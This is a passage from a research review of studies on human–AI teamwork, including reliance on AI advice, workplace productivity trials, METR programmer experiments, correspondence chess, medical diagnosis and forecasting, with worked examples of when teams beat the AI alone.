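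- When the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 34% of the time (677 of 2,016 cases).
- When the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 86% of the time (1,019 of 1,188 cases).

Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. But these counts look more like under-reliance, because the doctors often overrode the AI and 57% of those overrides were mistakes. Having to answer first may have made the doctors more attached to their answers.

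People can reduce both errors if they know where the AI is weak. Cabrera and colleagues told some participants how accurate the AI was on the groups of items it handled badly. This could raise the team's accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes on those items and relied on it more for everything else. The benefit varied between tasks, partly because people who know the AI is wrong don't always know the right answer.

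### Counting the same evidence twice

A person may also treat the AI's agreement as new evidence when it rests on something she already knew. Suppose an auditor distrusts an invoice because the supplier has sent faulty ones before, and the AI flags it for the same reason. If she thinks she has two reasons for suspicion, she has counted the supplier's record twice. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis.

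Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of AI help into the value of whatever the AI adds to what the person already knows and a penalty for using the AI's advice badly. The person does worse with the AI than without it whenever the penalty is larger than the value.

Kong and colleagues, a team with the same six members, developed this into the model that provided the realistic ceiling above. They define *overlap* as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who ignores overlap completely reaches a decision by computing:

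own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

Evidence here is a number that is positive if it favours one answer, negative if it favours the other, and further from zero when the evidence is stronger. Trust is 1 if the person takes the AI's evidence at face value. She gives that evidence the same weight however much of it is new to her, whereas a rational person would give less weight to evidence she already had.

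Their formulas show that overlap matters a lot for an auditor who is right 70% of the time and has a trust of 1. At 50% overlap, the team beats both partners as long as the AI's accuracy is below about 75%. At 90% overlap, the AI's accuracy has to be between about 68% and 71%. Below that range, the auditor would do better alone, and above it, the AI would.

A better AI can make the team worse. At 90% overlap, if the AI's accuracy rises from 50% (pure guesswork) to 61%, the auditor's accuracy with its help falls from 70% to about 69%. The AI's evidence is now strong enough to sway her but adds little to what she already knows. The loss is small, though it grows to about two points if she gives the AI twice the weight she should. Further improvement in the AI eventually reverses the loss, but by then the AI alone may be better than the team. Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone will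 eventually outperform the team if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

Kong and colleagues also tested the model on data from ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer, saw the response of one of two language models and then gave a final answer. Seeing the response raised workers' average accuracy from 61% to 82%. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Workers with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% it scored alone.

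Workers were held back here mainly by under-reliance, not double counting. They gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that weight, double counting could make them do worse than they did alone only if more than 86% of the AI's evidence overlapped with what they knew. The actual overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data rule out workers having ignored it entirely. The prediction that a stronger AI can hurt people through double counting still needs a test on a task with high overlap.

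When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that weighed the worker's confidence against GPT-4o's record on each question, which led to following GPT-4o 92% of the time. This raised the score to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. The same kind of rule lowered the score of teams using Llama by 1.4 points, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

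The GPT-4o result is the opposite of the one in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, where people working with the same model outscored it. One possible reason is that Kong and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI recommended a definite answer, and the AI may do better alone on those. Whether a team shows synergy can apparently depend on how researchers measure the AI's solo performance.

### Two studies in which the team came out ahead

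*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found synergy even though the machines were slightly better than the people. The task was to predict the results of neuroscience studies by telling a published abstract from a version with altered results. The 171 neuroscience experts each answered three questions and rated their confidence. Three versions of the language model Llama 2 each picked the abstract whose wording was more predictable to it, and the size of the difference in predictability served as its confidence.

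A formula then combined the answers. Each partner's confidence counted as positive for one abstract and negative for the other, and the formula added these numbers together with weights learned from the other questions. Adding an expert improved every team of one, two or three models. An expert and a model also did better than two models, because the models tended to find the same questions difficult. When the formula ignored confidence, the teams with an expert were no longer reliably better. (On the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues, ignoring confidence did no harm, since the networks were highly confident about almost everything.)

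This result fits the theory well, because the errors differed, confidence was informative, and the formula learned its weights from past answers, which the theorem by Peng and colleagues doesn't allow for. But the experts never saw the models' answers, so the study shows that experts had information the models lacked, but not whether they would have used the models' advice well. Yáñez and colleagues also chose questions on which the gap between experts and models was small, and models that weren't the best available, because a far better partner could have made synergy impossible. Llama 2 is now far behind the best models.

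People did make the final decisions in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they repeatedly decided how much stock to order. They earned money on sales and paid to store unsold stock. Participants who saw a language model's recommendation and its reasoning averaged 0.534 on a profit-based score. The better of the person alone and the AI alone scored 0.484, averaged over the game's three products, so the team's advantage was about 10%. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance.

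The people working "alone" had recommendations from a standard ordering algorithm, which the language model also received. Without this help, people would probably have scored lower, so the baseline is more likely to understate the team's advantage over unaided people than to exaggerate it.

Teams can also have a higher average without any individual doing better than both they and the AI would have done alone. If weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, the team average might still beat both solo averages. Baek and colleagues couldn't observe the same person playing the same game with and without the AI, but they could use the spread of scores to calculate the smallest share of people who must have benefited. That share was 60%, 30% and 36% for the three products. The average individual gain was clearly positive for only one product.

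Participants seem to have helped by noticing things that the AI missed. For instance, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock on the way. The AI didn't always detect this, and participants responded by ordering more than it recommended. They could order any quantity, so the limits on choosing between two answers didn't apply. Being able to change individual orders also appears to have mattered. In another version of the game, the AI placed the orders and participants could only give it written guidance every four rounds. Their average score was 0.464, no better than the AI's 0.482 on its own.

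## What AI help does to people's work

In workplace experiments, people do their own jobs or close copies of them, sometimes for months, so the results should be better evidence about productivity than those from an hour of labelling images. But researchers rarely test the AI alone, so most of these experiments can detect augmentation but not synergy.

### Customer support and consulting

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled agents resolved about a third more per hour, while the most experienced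 gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. The company chose who got the assistant first, so the comparison is reliable only if the groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

The economists think the assistant spread the habits of the best agents, whose chats were among its training examples. A new agent could learn something from many of its suggestions, but an expert would mostly see what she already did. In the terms of Kong and colleagues' model, the AI's evidence overlapped heavily with the expert's. The agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because those who had used it for a while kept some of their gains when it was down.

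An experiment at Boston Consulting Group shows how much the effect of AI help can depend on the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) describes a 2023 trial with 758 of the firm's consultants. About half of them did 18 tasks involved in developing a new product, ranging from generating ideas to persuasive writing. The rest had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers chose this problem because GPT-4, then the best available model, was bad at it. Within each group, they randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts.

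| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product: average quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| New product: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the product tasks, consultants with AI also took 25% less time. The published averages and standard deviations imply a Hedges' g of about 2.4 for quality with GPT-4 alone, far above the 0.64 average in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. This is probably partly because averaging each person's score over many tasks reduces the effect of luck, so scores vary less between people and g increases.

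On the business problem, the two groups with AI were right 19 percentage points less often than the group without it. But their answers were more coherent, so a manager who judged the answers by how well they read would have preferred those from the less accurate groups. The guide to prompting didn't help and may have made things worse. The AI group that received it was right 11 points less often than the other AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

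Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can do well a "jagged frontier", because AI can do one task well and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person. They deliberately chose a task beyond the frontier, so the result doesn't show how often consultants encounter such tasks. AI has also improved a lot since GPT-4. But the consultants relied on the AI too much even in their own field, and a better model's remaining weak spots aren't necessarily easier to recognise.

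### Novices and experts

*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI, summarises several early trials with programmers. In a laboratory experiment, programmers finished a small, well-defined task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. In field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, 4,867 programmers completed 26% more tasks when they had an assistant, and the less experienced ones gained the most, as in the customer-support study.

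AI can also help people do work they have no training for, which is closer to what Engelbart had in mind. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, a trial with 573 participants, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data-science tasks outside their skills. ChatGPT couldn't solve the tasks by itself. Consultants who had ChatGPT and training in how to use it scored higher on all three tasks than those who didn't, which suggests synergy as well as augmentation. However, they did worse than professional data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the other consultants, so their new ability seems to have depended on the tool.

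A larger trial in Germany had similar results. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues randomly gave some of 673 final-year IT apprentices access to AI. On tasks that went beyond the apprentices' training, AI raised performance by 26–31 percentage points. Gains tended to be larger on the tasks where apprentices without AI did worst. The researchers found no loss in apprentices' understanding of the tasks immediately afterwards.

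AI doesn't always narrow the gap in performance between people. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports an experiment with 128 employees of a multinational industrial company. AI saved time on all three kinds of work tested: finding information, presenting it and creating something new. For presenting and creating, quality improved and became more even, mainly because weaker performers caught up. For finding information, average quality fell and the differences between people grew.

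Newer tools could shift the advantage towards experts. The assistants of 2023 mostly suggested a reply or a few lines of code, but an *agent* can carry out a whole task by itself, running programs and correcting its own errors. Its user has to specify the right task and recognise a bad result, and both are easier for someone who knows the field. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an online guide to this research, argues that agents have already reversed the earlier pattern and now help people more the better they understand the problem.

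This is plausible, but the trials above are not good evidence for it. Brosch and colleagues found that the gains were generally larger among apprentices who knew more about AI, but knowing how to use AI is different from knowing the subject. A novice programmer may be very good at getting useful work out of a model. A better test would give novices and experts the same recent agent and the same problems, and compare them with novices and experts working without it.

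### A colleague instead of an AI

In the experiments so far, people without AI worked alone. But people at work can often ask a colleague, and a firm considering AI could instead put a second person on the job. Whether AI seems to help can therefore depend on whether it is compared with one person working alone or with people working together.

Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested both alternatives at Procter & Gamble, a large maker of consumer goods. They asked 776 professionals to develop ideas for real product problems. Participants worked either alone or in a pair made up of a commercial specialist and a technical one, and either with or without AI. The researchers assigned these conditions at random. *Having an AI on your team can increase performance, provide expertise*, an article by one of the researchers about an earlier version of the paper, gives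 the quality of the solutions relative to individuals without AI, in standard deviations:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0 (baseline) | 0.37 |
| Pair | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. A colleague added 0.24 without AI but only 0.02 with it, so the AI seems to have provided much of what the second person would have. For instance, without AI, technical specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced more balanced proposals.

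A firm relying on these averages could be too quick to break up its teams. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce solutions that ranked in the top tenth. Those top solutions may matter more than average quality if a company develops only its best few ideas, or a laboratory follows up only its most promising hypotheses.

A Penn State study looks less favourable to AI. In McAuliffe (2026), *Q&A*, two of the researchers, Clin Lai and Roger Beaty, describe comparing 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI. Partners took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and also wrote stories together. Human-AI pairs thought of about 12 uses for each object, while human pairs thought of about 10. The AI's suggestions were about 13 words long, compared with three for people's. Human-AI pairs at first seemed more original, but this advantage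 disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the AI's answers.

Human pairs produced more varied ideas than human-AI pairs, and the gap grew as they kept working. Part of the gap came from the participants' own ideas, which were more varied when their partner was human. Lai suggests that participants may have been less engaged when they worked with the AI.

Nobody in this comparison worked alone, so it can't show whether AI made people more or less creative than they would have been by themselves. Someone might have better ideas with AI than alone, and even better ideas with a colleague. The human pairs also used twice as much human time as the pairs of one person and an AI. Two people who each worked with an AI would have produced about 24 uses per object between them, though with more repetition. Partners also had to take turns, so the AI did about half of the work. In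 practice, someone could ask it for fifty ideas and keep the best three.

Within a single project, a human partner can also be better for some tasks and an AI partner for others. In Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents*, teams made advertisements, which the researchers tested online with about five million views. Human pairs produced better images, while people working with AI produced better text. Ads with better images got more clicks, as did ads with better text, so a firm would have had reason to use both kinds of team.

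### Programmers who felt faster

Most of the trials above measured output directly instead of relying on participants' impressions, and the two can differ greatly. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials with experienced open-source programmers, who work on software whose code is public. The first ran from February to June 2025 and had 16 participants. Each programmer listed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly chose which of those tasks the programmer could use AI for.

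The programmers expected AI to cut the time that tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been very small. Even so, the programmers were wrong about the size of the effect, and probably about its direction.

The programmers in this trial were experts working on large projects they already knew well, which may help explain why AI slowed them down when it had helped programmers in earlier trials. An AI new to the project could easily miss things that its maintainers took for granted, and they then had to check and correct its work. The software developer Simon Willison noted in an account of the trial that the programmers also differed in how much they had used AI tools before. Some of them may still have been learning. It's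 less clear why they didn't notice the slowdown. Perhaps work felt quicker when the AI did the tedious parts, even if waiting for it and checking its answers used up the time saved.

The second trial began in August 2025, after AI agents had become much more common. Ten of the original programmers returned, joined by 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks.

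| Trial | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A job that would take ten hours without AI would have taken 11.9 hours with it in the first trial. In the second, it would have taken 8.2 hours for the returning programmers and 9.6 for the new ones. The intervals around both later estimates include zero change, so neither estimate alone rules out that AI made no difference. The change between the trials is also hard to interpret because six of the original 16 programmers didn't return, and they may have differed from the ten who did.

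### How refusing to work without AI hides its benefits

METR thinks the true speed-up in late 2025 was probably larger than these estimates. By then, many programmers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. They would tend to be those who expected AI to help them the most. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made programmers more willing to refuse.

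In a survey, 30–50% of those who did take part said they hadn't submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, five would take nine hours each and the other five would take two hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. But if she submits only the first five to a trial, because she doesn't want to risk having to do the others by hand, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Randomly deciding which submitted tasks she can use AI for doesn't correct this, because the tasks where AI would help most are never submitted.

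Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Others let an agent run while they did something else, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. A few said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so a shorter time didn't always mean they had done the same work faster.

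The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not wanting to submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. So the 19% slowdown may apply only to tasks that programmers were willing to do without AI. The participant found it plausible that AI had slowed them down at the time, but much harder to believe that the newer, more capable models would.

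*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the published data to estimate roughly how much difference the missing work could make in the second trial. AI reduced task time by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks for which programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The programmer who seemed to benefit most saved an estimated 25%.

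TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the programmers were missing. It also assumed that AI would have saved seven percentage points more on the missing tasks than on the rest, and that the missing programmers would have benefited as much as the one who saved 25%. TFD chose these assumptions to make the estimate high, and they imply an average saving of about 20%. But the people who refused to take part might have benefited more than anyone who stayed, so the true average could be higher.

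METR concludes that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much more. The problem will grow as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to give it up. Higher pay and a shorter trial might persuade some people to work without AI. Researchers could also randomly choose which people use AI, rather than which tasks they use it for. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

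### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid this problem, since nobody has to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates for the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

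AI can increase the speed of people's work more than its value, because people use AI to do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on her main project. With AI, she does the same work in 30 hours and spends the other ten making interactive charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She now does 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. But if the charts are only as useful as 16 more hours on her main project would have been, her work is only 1.4 times as valuable as before.

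The value figure is closer to what matters for AI research, but it's harder to judge. Respondents estimated it in several ways, including how long they would need to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI an employer would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would need twice as long without AI should say they would have produced half the value in the same time, but answers to the time and fraction questions didn't match very well.

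METR gives several other reasons to doubt the numbers:

- In the early-2025 trial, programmers overestimated the time that AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.
- METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or they may have overcorrected.
- Seven people gave a figure of at least ten times for two or more of the value questions. The researchers could see public work by two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains.
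- Only about 2% of the people contacted by email responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

Respondents also put the value of AI help at 2 times for March 2026, up from 1.3 times, in retrospect, for March 2025, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is for a time when METR was running a trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The two results could both be right, because the survey included many other kinds of worker and asked about value instead of speed. It would still be risky to treat the rise in people's estimates as a measurement of how fast the benefit is growing.

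Records of what people produce can be used to check such reports. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output didn't rise by as much. With agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes. A programmer could therefore be right that they write code much faster, but still overestimate how much more software the firm was producing.

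### Comparing a newer AI with an older one

If too few people will work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this approach. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5.

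People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is more direct evidence than the survey or the earlier trials that the gain grows with better AI. Everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the work AI would help with most. They also had little reason to refuse to take part, since nobody had to give up AI.

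It was only a pilot with a single task, though, and speeding up a program suits AI well because an agent can try many changes and time each one. The same improvement in AI might make less difference to someone choosing what to research or trying to explain a confusing result.

The design also leaves the total gain over unaided work unknown. If people with Opus 4.6 were twice as fast as unaided people, for example, those with Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast, but comparing the two models can't show whether they were. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, the registration of a Harvard Business School trial planned for February 2026, similarly lists groups with custom-built agents, a centrally developed agent and standard AI tools, but no group without AI. Trials like these can show whether better AI makes people more productive, but researchers would also need to test each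 AI alone to find out how much of the improvement depends on the people.

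## What people still add as the machine improves

A team's lead over an unaided person can keep growing while its lead over the AI alone disappears, as with the auditor's three AI systems. If T, H and A are again the scores of the team, the person and the AI, the first lead is T − H and the second is T − A, which measures what the person adds to the AI.

Suppose an auditor working alone marks 700 of 1,000 invoices correctly. With an AI, she starts from its answers, fixes 30% of its errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers. The table shows her results as the AI improves, if those two rates stay constant.

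| AI alone | Errors she fixes | Right answers she spoils | Together | Lead over the auditor alone | Lead over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 12 | 708 | +8 | +108 |
| 800 | 60 | 16 | 844 | +144 | +44 |
| 900 | 30 | 18 | 912 | +212 | +12 |
| 950 | 15 | 19 | 946 | +246 | −4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 980 | +280 | −20 |

If she fixes a share f of the errors and spoils a share s of the right answers, and all scores are fractions, then:

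T − A = f(1 − A) − sA

This reaches zero when A = f/(f + s), which for her is about 94%. More careful checking would keep her useful for longer as the AI improves, but the care required increases quickly. If the AI is right 990 times out of 1,000, she would fix three of its ten errors, so she would have to spoil fewer than three of the 990 right answers to improve on its results.

Real people's rates won't stay constant. Someone might learn to recognise the AI's typical mistakes. Or they might stop checking an AI that is nearly always right, and then the team's score would end up close to the AI's.

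### Chess

Chess has a particularly long record because people were already playing alongside computers when the best players could still compete with them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match of "advanced chess" against Veselin Topalov, in which both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that he had lost his advantage in calculating tactics because the machines did that for both players.

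The best-known case of synergy is a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. According to Kasparov, the supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. The winners were two American amateurs who used three computers. Kasparov thought they beat teams with grandmasters because they were better at getting the machines to examine the right positions. Luck may have had a lot to do with who won a single tournament, but it was roughly what Vinge had hoped to see when he proposed letting such teams compete.

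Correspondence chess gives some idea of how long this advantage lasted. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines (chess programs). In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship and how much harder winning has become. He used to win by finding ideas that engines missed. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a move that kept an extra pawn, even though it let the opponent block the position and draw. Edwards played a rook move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for the engines to find.

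Newer engines based on neural networks have removed most of these chances. The winner of the fifth championship scored +12 (12 more wins than losses). Edwards won the 32nd with +2, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. The 34th final began in December 2024, and by August 2026 players had finished 54% of its games, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

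Players using engines now have a very large lead over unaided players. When Edwards checked some of his favorite old games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. The lead over an engine alone is harder to measure, because the championship doesn't include unattended engines. If some players still added much more than others, they should win at least occasionally, so a long run of draws suggests that players add little.

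But the draws don't prove that players add nothing. Very strong opponents tend to draw, and a slightly better move may not change the result. In the 32nd final, Edwards spent 37 moves forcing Sergey Osipov to advance a single pawn, part of a plan that went beyond what the engines could foresee. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. Edwards had to try something else, and the game was drawn. Games that finish early may also be more likely to be draws, so the remaining games in the 34th final could still include some wins. Entering a few unattended engines in a tournament would test more directly whether players add anything.

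### Medical diagnosis

Several medical trials have compared doctors alone, doctors with AI and the AI alone. Goh and colleagues ran an early one, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises. They gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, and randomly chose which doctors could use the language model GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. Having the model made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

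Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same kind of cases and scoring to test whether changing how doctors and AI work together would help. They customised GPT-4 to point out where its assessment and the doctor's agreed and disagreed, and to comment on both. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's assessment first, while others had to write their own before seeing it.

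A third trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), used harder cases and a stronger model. In it, 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed complex cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

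| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Lead over doctors alone | Lead over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary access | 74% | 76% | about 90% | +2 | about −14 |
| Customised GPT-4, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | +7 | −5 |
| Customised GPT-4, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | +10 | −2 |
| GPT-5, kidney cases | 37% | 58% | 77% | +20 | −20 |

The table shows that doctors working with AI can score far above unaided doctors and still fall equally far below the AI alone. It doesn't show a trend over time, because the kidney trial used different cases and a different score. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the teams were not statistically distinguishable from the AI alone, whose score is given as 87% in the detailed results and 90% in the abstract. Better ways of working may therefore remove most of the loss. But there were some signs in that trial that the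 answers doctors typed in influenced the AI's supposedly independent assessment, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

Participants in the kidney trial lost points mainly by rejecting good advice. GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis in 178 cases that they had first got wrong, but they corrected only 85. They changed only one of their 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one after seeing an incorrect suggestion.

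The problem persisted with a newer model. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. The paper's current version includes a trial from April 2026 in which 101 American doctors each wrote treatment plans for six of these cases. For two cases they had conventional resources, for two they also had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any tools they liked. Doctors wrote better plans with access to AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

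Wu and colleagues also found that doctors often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the result would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's. The score penalised harmful recommendations as well as missing ones, so longer plans didn't automatically score higher. The doctors evidently had something to add, but it was worth less than the recommendations they left out.

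But another AI might fill the same gaps. When Wu and colleagues had AI models review or combine each other's plans, the results could be better than any single model's, especially when the models came from different companies and a strong one did the final review. So the fairest test of what a doctor adds may be a comparison with a team of AI systems.

All these trials used written cases, for which someone had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. Results may differ in a clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 facilities in Kenya, where clinical officers (health workers who do much of a doctor's job) worked with or without a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure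 were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so it is uncertain whether the AI helped. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. The trial also had no AI-alone group, so it can't show what the clinical officers added to the AI.

### Forecasting

Nobody knows the answers to forecasting questions yet, so an AI can't have learned them in training. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

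| Period | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals each still beat every bot in summer 2026.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate benchmark. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.) But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these people worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions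 and update their answers. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. It applies less to the Metaculus result, where the bots competed with the combined forecasts of ten people on current questions.

These contests pit people against AI instead of pairing them, so they don't measure either lead. They do suggest that forecasting is a good place to look for synergy, because people and AI usually gain the most from each other when they are about equally accurate. *AI-augmented predictions* (2025) compared people who had language-model assistants with a control group that had a less advanced model. It found that the assistants improved accuracy, which is evidence of augmentation, though with older models.

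Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, did include AI alone. Participants estimated the probabilities of events listed on Polymarket, a prediction market. Ming scored them by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaging the results and multiplying by 100. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 25. Ming then sorted the participants who had AI into three groups by how they used it.

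| Forecaster | Number of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Person without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Person who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Person who used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Person who worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

All 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. The nine people in the last row appear to have achieved synergy, since even the two best models had an error of 4.6. Ming found that these nine scored much higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's perspectives. General cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people without AI, but not among all those with it.

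This was a small pilot, and the difference between the nine people and the average AI model could be due to chance (p = 0.06). People also weren't randomly assigned a way of using AI, so the successful ones might have done well for reasons other than how they used it. For example, market prices were public and had an error of 3.5, so participants who looked them up could have done about as well as the best group. Ming plans a larger study that will assign people a way of working where possible.

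*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people and AI traded in the same prediction market on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The AI traders relied on 41 features of each paper, such as its statistical evidence and where it appeared. Markets that included people usually did at least as well as those with only AI traders, except in marketing and education. But the experiment covered only five studies in each of six fields, and the AI traders were much simpler than current language models.

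### Mathematics

AI systems can now solve important open problems in mathematics, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives this as a reason for no longer doubting that language models can generate insights near the limits of human knowledge. When an AI finds a proof, people may still have chosen the problem, guided the search or checked the result, and these contributions are easy to confuse.

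First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems, keeps them separate. For its *Third Batch* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems that had come up naturally in research and that people had solved but not published. The proofs could be at most 12 pages. After a first round of refereeing, the organisers chose ten problems.

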